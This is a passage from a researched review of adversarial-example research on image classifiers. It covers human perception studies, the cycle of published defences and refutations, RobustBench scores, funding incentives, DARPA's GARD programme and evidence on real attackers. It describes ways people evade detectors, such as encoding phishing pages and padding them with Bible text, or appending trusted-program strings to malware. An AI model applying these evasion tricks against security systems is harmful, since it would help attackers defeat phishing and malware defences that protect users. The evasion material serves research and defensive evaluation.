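| Handwritten digits, under 5% of pixels on average (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, distance of 6 (L2) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, largest change of 0.1 (L∞) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures give the share of answers that matched the original label. For the digits, a member of the team edited each picture by hand, changing about 35 of its 784 pixels, which can be enough to turn one digit into another. Only 3 per cent of people's answers matched because they read the new digit correctly, but the label copied from the original picture was now wrong. For the photographs, software made both altered sets, keeping one as similar as possible to the originals in structure and making the other as different as possible. When distance was measured in L2, people's accuracy differed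 by 32 percentage points between the two sets, although both were exactly the same distance from the originals.

These photograph budgets are larger than usual. The L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5, and the L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. The study therefore does not show that the common budgets for CIFAR-10 let an attacker change what a picture depicts. Sharif and colleagues also stress that published attacks may still be hard to see, because the software that makes them is not designed to mislead people.

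Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered images of digits within perturbation budgets that defended networks could withstand, some of them provably. Human labellers judged that the changes had turned the digits into different ones. The networks kept giving the original answer, as their designers had intended, but that answer was now wrong. Standard scoring still counts it as a success for the defence because it always treats the original label as correct.

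### Viewers with very little time

People may also be less immune to these attacks than is usually assumed. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. They then showed 38 people each resulting image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

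Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues included a control in which they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept the amount of noise the same but spoiled its match with the picture. Another test checked whether the perturbation steered people's choices by using pictures that showed neither of the two options. For example, a viewer might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". The researchers found that the perturbations influenced people's answers.

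Each pixel could change by up to 32 brightness steps, or 40 when neither answer option was correct, and viewers could see the noise. With unlimited time, people still recognised the original object. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that invisible changes fool people. It fits better with the scientific case, because it suggests that some patterns that sway networks are also meaningful to the human visual system.

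### Experts choosing a budget for ballots

If no formula predicts what people notice, a researcher can ask people who know the application. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, did this for ballots. In their scenario, an attacker who controls a printer adds faint marks to empty voting bubbles so that a classifier counts them as filled, while voters see nothing suspicious. The researchers printed examples with various budgets and showed them to six US election-security experts. By majority vote, the panel judged these to be unnoticeable:

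- a change of up to 16/255 in every pixel (L∞)
- a straight-line distance of 2 (L2)
- changes that add up to 20 (L1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes)
- a single altered pixel (L0)

Having a panel set the budget is closer to a real application than copying a number from earlier papers, and the panel's L∞ budget is twice the customary one for CIFAR-10. But it is the judgement of six specialists, not a measurement of how many voters or poll workers would notice the marks on a real ballot. Kamal and colleagues describe 8/255 as the established imperceptible budget for CIFAR-10, although Redgrave and Czajka's viewers usually spotted changes of that size in bird photographs.

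Printing also changed which attacks worked best. L2 and L∞ attacks were generally the most effective on digital images, but after the images were printed and scanned, the L1 attack was the most effective against three of the four classifiers. A norm that suits digital images may therefore be the wrong one for studying attacks on printed images, even when the perturbation limit is the right size.

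The evidence on human viewers supports the focus on small norms much less than the evidence on networks does. A tight enough limit keeps a change hard to see, but a model with high robust accuracy may still fail on other changes that people overlook.

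## How publishing, benchmarks and funding rewarded the work

Researchers who doubt that a pixel norm matches human vision may still use one if conferences accept and agencies fund work that relies on it. From about 2017, small perturbations offered a steady supply of such work. One team would publish a defence, then another would publish an attack that defeated it, leaving the problem open for the next defence.

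### The cycle of defence and refutation

By 2017, researchers had proposed many ways to make networks classify altered pictures correctly, and most had not worked. Some researchers tried instead to detect altered pictures and reject them, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. One detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5 per cent of attacks by someone unaware of it. An attacker who took it into account succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 per cent larger than an undefended network required. Against attacks designed for them, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

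ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted nine defences for 2018 that claimed to resist white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless to attackers. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network processes the picture, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. Pictures that fool the network still exist, but they are harder to find. Athalye and colleagues searched for them in other ways and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The remaining two defences used adversarial training. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, still classified 47 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10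 pictures correctly.

The standard rules made these refutations decisive. Athalye and colleagues kept to the norm and budget that each defence paper had chosen. They note that ignoring those limits would often have been easier but would not have contradicted the paper's claims. Since both sides accepted the same limit, a lower accuracy under it was enough to show the original figure was wrong. By contrast, the two sides in a dispute over a spam filter might have argued about whether the attacker's emails would still sell anything.

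Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas the defence's designers must show that no attack can succeed. A refutation was therefore a clear result that was enough for a paper, and it left room for someone else to propose a better defence.

Researchers tried to break the cycle. In guidelines published in 2019, Carlini and colleagues warned against testing a new defence only with existing attacks at their default settings, because those attacks had been tuned to earlier defences. They called for adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then defeated all thirteen of the recent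 defences they examined, from ICLR and two other leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), using techniques that were already well known.

All thirteen papers used a norm to limit the attacker's changes to the input. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so their result does not give a failure rate for the whole field. But it shows that reviewers at the most selective conferences had accepted at least thirteen papers that overstated how robust their defences were.

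*Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) partly blames the way conferences choose papers for the publication of flawed defences. Three conferences had each recently received between 50 and 100 papers on defences, too many for the few expert reviewers, so some flawed papers got in by luck. Authors also had little reason to look hard for weaknesses in a defence they had spent months building, since reviewers rarely accept a paper reporting that an idea failed.

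Carlini adds that reviewers rejected good papers on defences against more restricted attackers because they expected a defence to work under every threat model. This is one expert's impression and isn't based on a count of reviewers' decisions. If he is right, researchers who tailored the attacker's limits to a particular application may have been at a disadvantage.

### A shared score

By 2020, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. Croce and colleagues created their ranking, RobustBench, to determine which did. They test each model with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that the user doesn't need to adjust. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one uses no gradients. The attacks run in turn, each on the pictures that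 the network still classifies correctly, and a researcher can compute the score with a single command.

To make the scores comparable, Croce and colleagues excluded defences whose networks have zero gradients, involve randomness, or run a search of their own while classifying a picture, because no standard attack reliably measures their robustness. They accept that these exclusions may bias the ranking. They also call resistance to small changes "necessary but not sufficient", and defend research on it partly because robustness has uses outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret.

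The main ranking uses CIFAR-10 and an L∞ budget of 8/255. These are some of the scores that RobustBench listed in April 2026:

| Model | Untouched pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' defence, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model in March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Leading model, published in 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best score had risen by almost 30 percentage points in six years. The leading model is a very large network trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, the best score on RobustBench is only 42.66 per cent. The newest entries in the main ranking date from 2024. Researchers may have lost interest as they moved to language models, or the maintainers may have stopped adding entries.

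Leading machine-learning conferences published this kind of work. Of the 98 defended models in the main ranking, 48 come from papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. That share is not an acceptance rate, since some papers supplied several models and Croce and colleagues took most of their early entries from leading conferences. Some published defences did not work. One model from ICLR 2020 and another from ICCV 2019, a leading vision conference, score below 0.3 per cent.

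Researchers continued to propose and refute defences within the ranking. MeanSparse, an addition to already trained networks, seemed to raise the leading model's score under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. An attack tailored to MeanSparse lowered the score to 73.10, slightly below the model's original score. On another network, MeanSparse seemed to raise the score from 71.07 to 72.08 per cent, but the tailored attack lowered it to 68.94.

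The standard rules made it possible to automate part of the work of tailoring an attack to refute a defence. Tramèr and colleagues had said in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles them from reusable parts. In tests on 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0 and 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, and did about as well or better on the rest.

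In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka trace such public rankings to DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Artificial intelligence researchers had repeatedly promised more than they delivered, and DARPA needed a way to judge their progress. In the late 1980s it began to set concrete tasks, release data for them, and score competing systems on examples their designers had not seen.

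Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that researchers have since come to use benchmarks to coordinate whole research programmes. They describe an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. RobustBench has all the parts they list: a defined problem, standard data, a measure of success and a public ranking. Under the iron rule, a researcher can more easily justify a method that raises robust accuracy from 70 to 71 per cent than a more realistic limit for the attacker, because the new limit has no earlier score to beat.

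A benchmark score directly supports conclusions only about similar data under the same rules. Broader conclusions require evidence that the results carry over. Freiesleben and Zezulka find good evidence that the ranking of models on ImageNet carries over to other collections of photographs, although the models' exact accuracies do not. They do not assess robustness rankings. Mądry and colleagues' defence failed on digits with altered backgrounds, which is a reason for caution about assuming that those rankings carry over too.

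Competing on one score can also lead researchers to overlook losses on other measures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with ordinary networks. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, the defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on untouched pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Papers on defences report the defended model's accuracy on such pictures, but according to Bunzel they rarely say how much the defence has lowered it. The best robust accuracy Bunzel gives, 75.28 per cent, is MeanSparse's AutoAttack score from before the tailored attack reduced it.

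### What researchers said they valued, and who paid them

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to add a statement about the ethical and social consequences of their work. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) used these statements to study the values of researchers who work on attacks and defences. The team searched the titles of the conference's 1,918 accepted papers, checked the results by hand, and found 91 papers (almost 5 per cent) on adversarial examples, poisoned training data or stolen models. At least two members read each of these papers and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

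Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement. Albert and colleagues found that in 62 of these statements, the authors assumed robustness is good whatever the system is for. In 11, the authors did not, often because they thought the value of robustness depended on how people would use the system, and the other 15 statements were unclear. In 38 statements, the authors also treated attackers as bad and defenders as good.

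Researchers who believe that robustness is always good would find the standard rules natural, because they can try to make a classifier more robust without asking who would attack it or whether the attack would do any harm. But Albert and colleagues were investigating why so few researchers used attacks to protect people from systems such as facial recognition. They did not record which papers used a norm limit, so their figures cannot show whether this belief was more common among people who studied small perturbations. The statements are also a poor guide to researchers' values, since 58 of the 88 mainly repeated their papers' conclusions.

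Albert and colleagues also found that military bodies had funded 32 of the 91 papers, other government bodies 60 and companies 28. Many papers had more than one source of funding. Albert and colleagues suggest that government and military money drives many advances in the field, but warn against assuming that military funding leads directly to offensive uses. They give no figures for the rest of the conference, so readers can't tell whether a military share of 35 per cent was unusual.

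### DARPA's attempt to widen the problem

At least one military funder wanted researchers to look beyond small perturbations. In February 2019, DARPA invited proposals for a four-year programme called GARD. In its call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA describes a field that "focuses on approaches where imperceptible perturbations" could deceive a classifier. It calls many existing measures of robustness "simplistic" and less relevant to security. It describes adversarial training as promising, but says the method protects only against changes measured in the chosen norm. When it announced the programme, DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a classifier read as a 45 mph speed limit.

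DARPA did offer money for research beyond small-perturbation attacks on images. Every team developing defences had to work on still images as well as audio, video or both. The agency planned at least one physical-world test in each of the programme's three phases, and the programme also covered poisoned training data. DARPA would not fund research solely on resisting one specific attack.

Other conditions tied the programme to existing research. Teams had to develop their defences using published attacks, and inventing new attacks for this purpose was outside the programme's scope. DARPA noted that most published work altered digital images, that much less dealt with audio, and that nobody had published a physical attack on an audio system. Its example of a standard defence for comparison was the one by Mądry and colleagues, which relies on a perturbation budget.

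That comparison was part of how DARPA planned to measure success. Let N be a system's accuracy without an attack or a defence, P its accuracy under attack without a defence, B its accuracy under attack with the standard defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defence. The two main scores were

$$\frac{M-P}{N-P} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

The first measure is the share of lost accuracy that the new defence restores. The second divides the accuracy it restores by the accuracy the standard defence restores. CIFAR-10 was too simple for GARD, but its RobustBench figures can illustrate the calculation. With N = 94.78, P = 0, B = 44.04 and M = 73.71, the leading model would score about 0.78 on the first measure and 1.67 on the second. DARPA's final targets for pictures were above 0.95 and 3. In this example, even a perfect defence could reach only 2.15 on the second measure,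 so a target of 3 makes sense only for tests on which the standard defence does much worse.

According to DARPA's web page *GARD*, the programme's teams built a platform for testing defences, a set of software tools, and a collection of practice defences for researchers to study. They also assembled a dataset for testing physical patches, which are conspicuous patterns that attackers can place in a scene to fool object detectors. DARPA (2021) announced the public release of the platform, data and tools in December 2021. Researchers studying physical attacks could then use shared resources, as those studying small perturbations had done for years.

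These documents do not show how DARPA divided its money between kinds of attack, and announcements of individual grants can be vague about this. For example, *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, from UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, describes a grant for safeguards against "deception attacks", a term that covers small perturbations and most of the alternatives.

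### Attack papers and defence papers

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field rewards attacks more than defences. The authors of an attack paper need to find only one case in which a system fails. The authors of a defence paper must show that it holds up against many attackers without making the system much slower or less accurate, and a later attack may still overturn their result. Zhang examined the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The balance varied with where the papers appeared:

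| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| CVPR, a computer vision conference | 4.64 |
| Security conferences and journals | 2.10 |
| AI conferences and journals | 1.12 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

The overall balance between attack and defence papers depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The totals for all 16 reviews, which count some papers more than once, are 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to one. Leaving out the review of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the review of certified robustness raises it to 1.92.

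Certified defences usually rely on a norm limit, so the second of these reviews covers an area in which work on small perturbations led to many more defences than attacks. Zhang also counted papers in 21 other surveys. One, on adversarial examples in object recognition, cites 27 attack papers and 45 defence papers, whereas another, on physical attacks on surveillance systems, cites 25 and 7. Two surveys are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is what one would expect if a fixed limit made defences, as well as attacks, easier to publish.

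Zhang's counts don't show how conferences treated small-perturbation research in particular, because they also include work on stolen models, private data and chatbots. They reflect which papers reviews cited, so they don't show what researchers submitted or what conferences rejected. Zhang also considers a more favourable explanation for the surplus of attacks, that researchers need to understand how systems fail before they can defend them. He finds this less convincing for adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for years.

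### Whether the rewards explain the choice

There is good evidence that researchers could build careers by studying small perturbations, but none of these studies compares the rewards with those for studying other attacks. Similar incentives exist throughout machine learning, and researchers who classify ordinary photographs also compete on public rankings and publish when they beat the best score. So these incentives can explain why researchers wanted a problem with a clear score, but not why they chose small perturbations.

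Reviewers' decisions would provide a more direct test. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of many rejected papers. Researchers could compare the acceptance rate for defences tested under a norm limit with the rate for equally careful defences tested against attackers from a real application. A much higher rate for the first group would support Carlini's impression of what reviewers wanted.

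Timing also limits how much rankings and grants can explain. By mid-2018, before DARPA announced GARD and before RobustBench existed, Gilmer and colleagues could already cite 70 papers on defences against restricted changes. The 2017 competition came earlier, but its organisers were responding to a problem that was already popular. Rankings probably did more to keep researchers working on small perturbations than to attract them, and GARD was partly an attempt to draw them away.

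Publication could have favoured small-perturbation attacks from the beginning, since authors always need results that reviewers can assess. But this explanation is hard to separate from the convenience of studying such attacks. Organisers of competitions and rankings need a limit on the attacker that a computer can check, such as a maximum norm for the perturbation.

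## What real attackers and companies do

Many researchers justified their work on small perturbations by saying that attackers could use them against working systems. Incident records, a contest and surveys of companies contain hardly any evidence of criminals using the attacks common in research papers, although researchers have used such an attack to get past Gmail's malware detection.

### The scenarios in the papers

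Gilmer and colleagues took five of the real-world examples in defence papers and asked whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose a small perturbation.

The most common example was a stop sign with slight changes that make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash doesn't need to keep the changes slight. Putting a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it over takes less effort and no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the makers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs even without attackers. Even in the research that demonstrated the attack on real signs, the changes were easy to see.

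In three other examples, a person may check the machine's answer:

- *Cheques.* A forger alters a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. A teller who compares the picture with the transaction will see the real amount and reverse the payment. An ordinary forgery would fool the teller as well.
- *Licence plates.* A driver with an altered plate gains little from fooling a traffic camera, because anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can challenge it, and a person will then look at the photograph. A retractable cover or fake mud hides the plate from both the software and the reviewer.
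- *Face recognition.* An intruder wears patterned glasses that make the software take him for someone with access. A guard may compare his face with the picture the software has matched it to. A good mask would fool both.

In each case, a small perturbation makes the machine misclassify an input that a person still sees correctly. This helps the attacker only in the narrow set of circumstances where someone looks at the input but nobody compares it with the machine's answer.

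The fifth example was malware, where real attackers certainly exist. But nobody judges a program by looking at its bytes, and malware authors already encrypt their code differently in each copy, which changes most of the file. Gilmer and colleagues thought it implausible that these attackers would limit themselves to small changes to a randomly chosen malicious program. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) described it as still unclear how the standard rules applied to vision systems in use.

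A demonstration from August 2026 is similar to the licence plate example. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes an attempt to confuse Flock cameras, which record passing vehicles and their plates, by covering a whole car in a pattern. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026), the cameras did not recognise it as a car. The pattern would have been obvious to anyone on the street. In the same month, Paganini's *Project noRecognition* (2026) reported that researchers had tested 31 million patterns for disrupting surveillance software, with promising results but significant gaps between simulation and real-world use. These were demonstrations by researchers, not crimes, but they are evidence that people who want to defeat a camera are willing to use visible changes.

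### Attacks with no change at all

An attacker may only need to submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed was open to this attack, because every one made some mistakes on ordinary test data.

Many defences also make the attack easier, because they lower accuracy on untouched inputs. On RobustBench, an ordinary network misclassifies 5.22 per cent of untouched CIFAR-10 pictures and the defended network by Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.86 per cent. An attacker who submits random test pictures would need about 19 attempts on average to find an error in the ordinary network,

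$$\frac{1}{0.0522} \approx 19,$$

but only about eight to find one in the defended network.

Gilmer and colleagues found people doing something similar for fun. "Not Hotdog" was a popular phone app that checked whether a photograph showed a hot dog. Users posted its mistakes on Twitter, including photographs of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They apparently knew nothing about the model and didn't try to hide what they were doing.

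Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate passage. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The test set attack gives the attacker whatever mistakes turn up. The fast gradient sign method turns almost any picture into a mistake in a single step, and the result often fools other networks too. This is a fair defence of studying gradient attacks when the attacker needs a particular input to get through, but a spammer can write a thousand versions of an advertisement and doesn't need any particular one to get through.

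### Phishing pages and old tricks

In July 2022, researchers and people from industry met at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, to discuss the security of machine learning. Several industry participants remarked that "real attackers guess". The seminar led to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a joint paper by academics and employees of security and technology companies.

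"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" starts with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. The paper found no incident there that stemmed from adversarial examples or in which someone had computed gradients.

A security company then gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate well-known brands to steal passwords. The detector used deep learning, and in July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest and found tricks that had been around for decades.

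PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reproduces a record from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, that appears to describe the same pages. The commonest tricks were these:

| Trick | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Writing the company's name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
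| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |

The blurred and stretched logos are perturbations in a sense, but anyone can make them by hand and see the result. The tricks also got past only one part of the system, and according to the same record, other components still identified the sites as phishing.

Phishing is a good test because the attacker has to deceive people as well as software. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) studied hundreds of pages that had got past a similar detector. Most were so poorly made that people would probably have been suspicious. The team showed examples to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some of the better pages deceived nearly everyone, including experts in information technology, but most people recognised others as fake. Many phishers evidently do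 not try very hard to hide their changes.

But the 9,000 pages may leave out the most successful attacks of every kind. The detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe estimates how likely it is that a page imitates a known brand. It blocks pages with high scores, lets through those with low scores, and sends the ones in between to human operators. A skilled attacker would try to get a score low enough for the page to go through without reaching the operators. If the detector that supplied the 9,000 pages worked the same way, they all came from the middle group.

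The third piece of evidence was a contest held in August and September 2021 and described in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021). The organisers supplied ten phishing pages and seven increasingly difficult detectors. Entrants could change a page's source code as much as they liked, as long as the page still looked identical in a browser. They won a point each time a detector rated a page's probability of phishing below 10 per cent, up to a maximum of 70. Ties went to the entrant who had sent fewer queries to the detectors.

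Four of the nine entrants scored 70. The winners, a team from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries. They encoded the whole phishing page as a string of letters and digits, mixed it with lines from the Bible to make the text look more natural to the detector, and added a short script to rebuild the page in the browser. Ryan Reeves, who came third with 608 queries, went through a list of popular websites until he found one that all seven detectors accepted, Adobe's home page. He then hid the phishing pages inside a copy of it. The organisers' testers, who knew something about how the detectors worked, had needed about 5,000 queries.

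These solutions were invisible to a person looking at the page but changed nearly all the code the detectors examined. The contest is weaker evidence that real attackers prefer such tricks, because the tie-breaking rule discouraged automated attacks. The Kaspersky team said it couldn't use the standard methods because it needed to save queries. The fourth-place entrant used 9,982 queries and scored just as many points.

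Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's cost. The winners used the fewest queries but were the last of the leading teams to submit their solution. Reeves was the first, so an attacker who pays for developers' time might have preferred his solution.

Attackers also have to deal with more than one model. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop attacks that rely on many attempts, and deep learning is most useful in the last, which few events reach. The filter does not respond immediately, so spammers may not know which message got them caught, or that a model was involved. This makes it difficult to find a weakness by trial and error, let alone by following a gradient.

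Academic papers rarely covered such matters. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers accepted by the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and classed 88 of them, about 6 per cent, as adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning. Only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and none counted the cost of human effort. This suggests that even security researchers seldom asked whether an attack would be worthwhile for the attacker. The review does not show how common small perturbations were, because the 88 papers cover stolen models and poisoned data as well as misleading inputs.

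Attacks on newer systems can be just as simple. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports what a Microsoft team found by attacking the company's own products to look for weaknesses. Rudimentary methods could trick many vision models, and gradient attacks were often impractical or unnecessary because most commercial systems don't give outsiders full access to the model.

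### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how much access attackers have. It asked what someone outside the company could see or change, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied types of attack. Two of these corrupt a model during training, one feeds it misleading inputs, one copies it, and two extract information about its training data.

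All six attacks were possible against some of the systems. But a white-box attack with misleading inputs requires that outsiders can obtain the model and submit inputs to it, which was true for only 4.1 per cent of respondents. The conditions for a black-box attack held for 34.6 per cent.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that eleven published black-box attacks need:

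| Queries | Respondents whose systems allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

(The other 19.1 per cent did not answer.) They correctly conclude that researchers have concentrated on a range that is rare in practice. But this makes the attacks sound less usable than they are, because a system that allows unlimited queries also allows 500. On these figures, about 24 per cent of respondents permit at least 1,000 queries, enough for ten of the eleven attacks.

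Many industrial systems also have relatively few inputs for a small-perturbation attack to change. More than half of the respondents worked with data that had between 10 and 1,000 input values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture, so an attacker has fewer tiny changes to add up. With 100 inputs, the attack on the linear classifier described earlier would move the score by only 0.06 instead of 1.93. A real model with few inputs would probably give each one more weight, so the difference would be smaller.

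Most of the survey's respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points. Respondents could report only the forms of access they knew about, so real exposure may be higher. Nearly half said they adapted models made by someone else. If the original model is public, an attacker can develop an attack on it and hope that the adapted version makes the same mistake.

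That hope often fails. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites a test in which at most 33 per cent of such attacks succeeded under realistic conditions, compared with 100 per cent when the attacker knew everything.

Companies have not treated the threat as urgent. In a 2020 study by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and others, only 6 of 28 companies in 11 industries were ready to assign staff to making their models robust, according to Raff and colleagues. The low number may reflect a lack of awareness more than a lack of danger, since other surveys have found that most practitioners know little about attacks on machine learning. Either way, researchers were not responding to demand from the companies they hoped to protect.

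### When a robust model pays for itself

A company may have good reason to leave a model undefended even if attacks are possible, because robust models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues work out when the benefit of robustness outweighs the lost accuracy.

Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy A and a robust one has accuracy A − z, and that a share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than any others. The two models cost the same when

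$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z).$$

The left side is the cost of the ordinary model's mistakes on normal inputs, plus the cost of the attacks. The right side is the same for the robust model. Rearranging gives

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n(1-p)\,z.$$

Now the left side is what the company saves by stopping attacks, and the right side is what it loses through extra mistakes on normal inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to

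$$z = pA.$$

The robust model is therefore worth using only if it loses less accuracy than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the attack rate. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points, so its accuracy must be above 94.05 per cent.

Counting the errors on 10,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks, confirms the result. The ordinary model gets all 100 attacks wrong and 5 per cent of the 9,900 normal inputs, which is 495, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05 per cent accuracy gets 5.95 per cent of all 10,000 inputs wrong, which is also 595.

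The answer changes a great deal if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. An honest customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster will move the money out of reach. If each successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model in the example needs to be only about 86.3 per cent accurate.

The rule is generous to robust models in one respect, because real ones do much worse on attacked inputs than on others. If C is a defended model's accuracy on untouched inputs and R its accuracy under attack, and both kinds of error cost the same, the defence breaks even when the share of attacks is

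$$p = \frac{A-C}{A-C+R}.$$

In the RobustBench scores for CIFAR-10, for example, the defence by Mądry and colleagues would make fewer errors overall than the ordinary network only if more than 14.8 per cent of inputs were attacks. For the leading model from 2024, the threshold is 1.5 per cent. The loss of accuracy is now much easier to justify, though an ordinary network as large as the leading model would probably be more accurate than the one in this comparison, which would raise the 1.5 per cent threshold. The calculation also assumes that attackers keep to the perturbation budget. If they use other methods, the company loses accuracy and may gain no protection.

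Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a similar comparison of three models from a paper by Goodfellow and two co-authors. In it, one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time, and a version of adversarial training was never the best choice.

Nobody has good figures for how often attacks occur. Raff and colleagues rate the likelihood of different attacks as low, medium or close to zero, but only by their own judgment. They suggest that companies check a random sample of their models' answers by hand, which would put a probable upper limit on the attack rate. They also recommend cheaper protections, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules, or retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working.

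They then reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS. In one that involved criminals, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. They were impersonating other people, so it didn't matter how much they changed a photograph. In another case, adding text copied from the list of trusted programs in Cylance's antivirus software made malicious files look harmless to it. Raff and colleagues considered robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies there, but the attack was a rediscovery of the spammers' old trick of adding innocent words.

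They still recommend robustness for governments, banks and companies whose models many other businesses rely on, because attackers have more to gain from these targets.

### Attacks that nobody has recorded

The lack of known cases doesn't prove that attackers never use small perturbations. A successful attack may go unnoticed, especially if it is designed to look normal, and a company that does notice may keep quiet. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which practitioners reported attacks with misleading inputs, though that could mean anything from a gradient attack to a misspelt spam email. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" when they ask whether real attackers compute gradients, and they call for forensic methods that could be used to find out.

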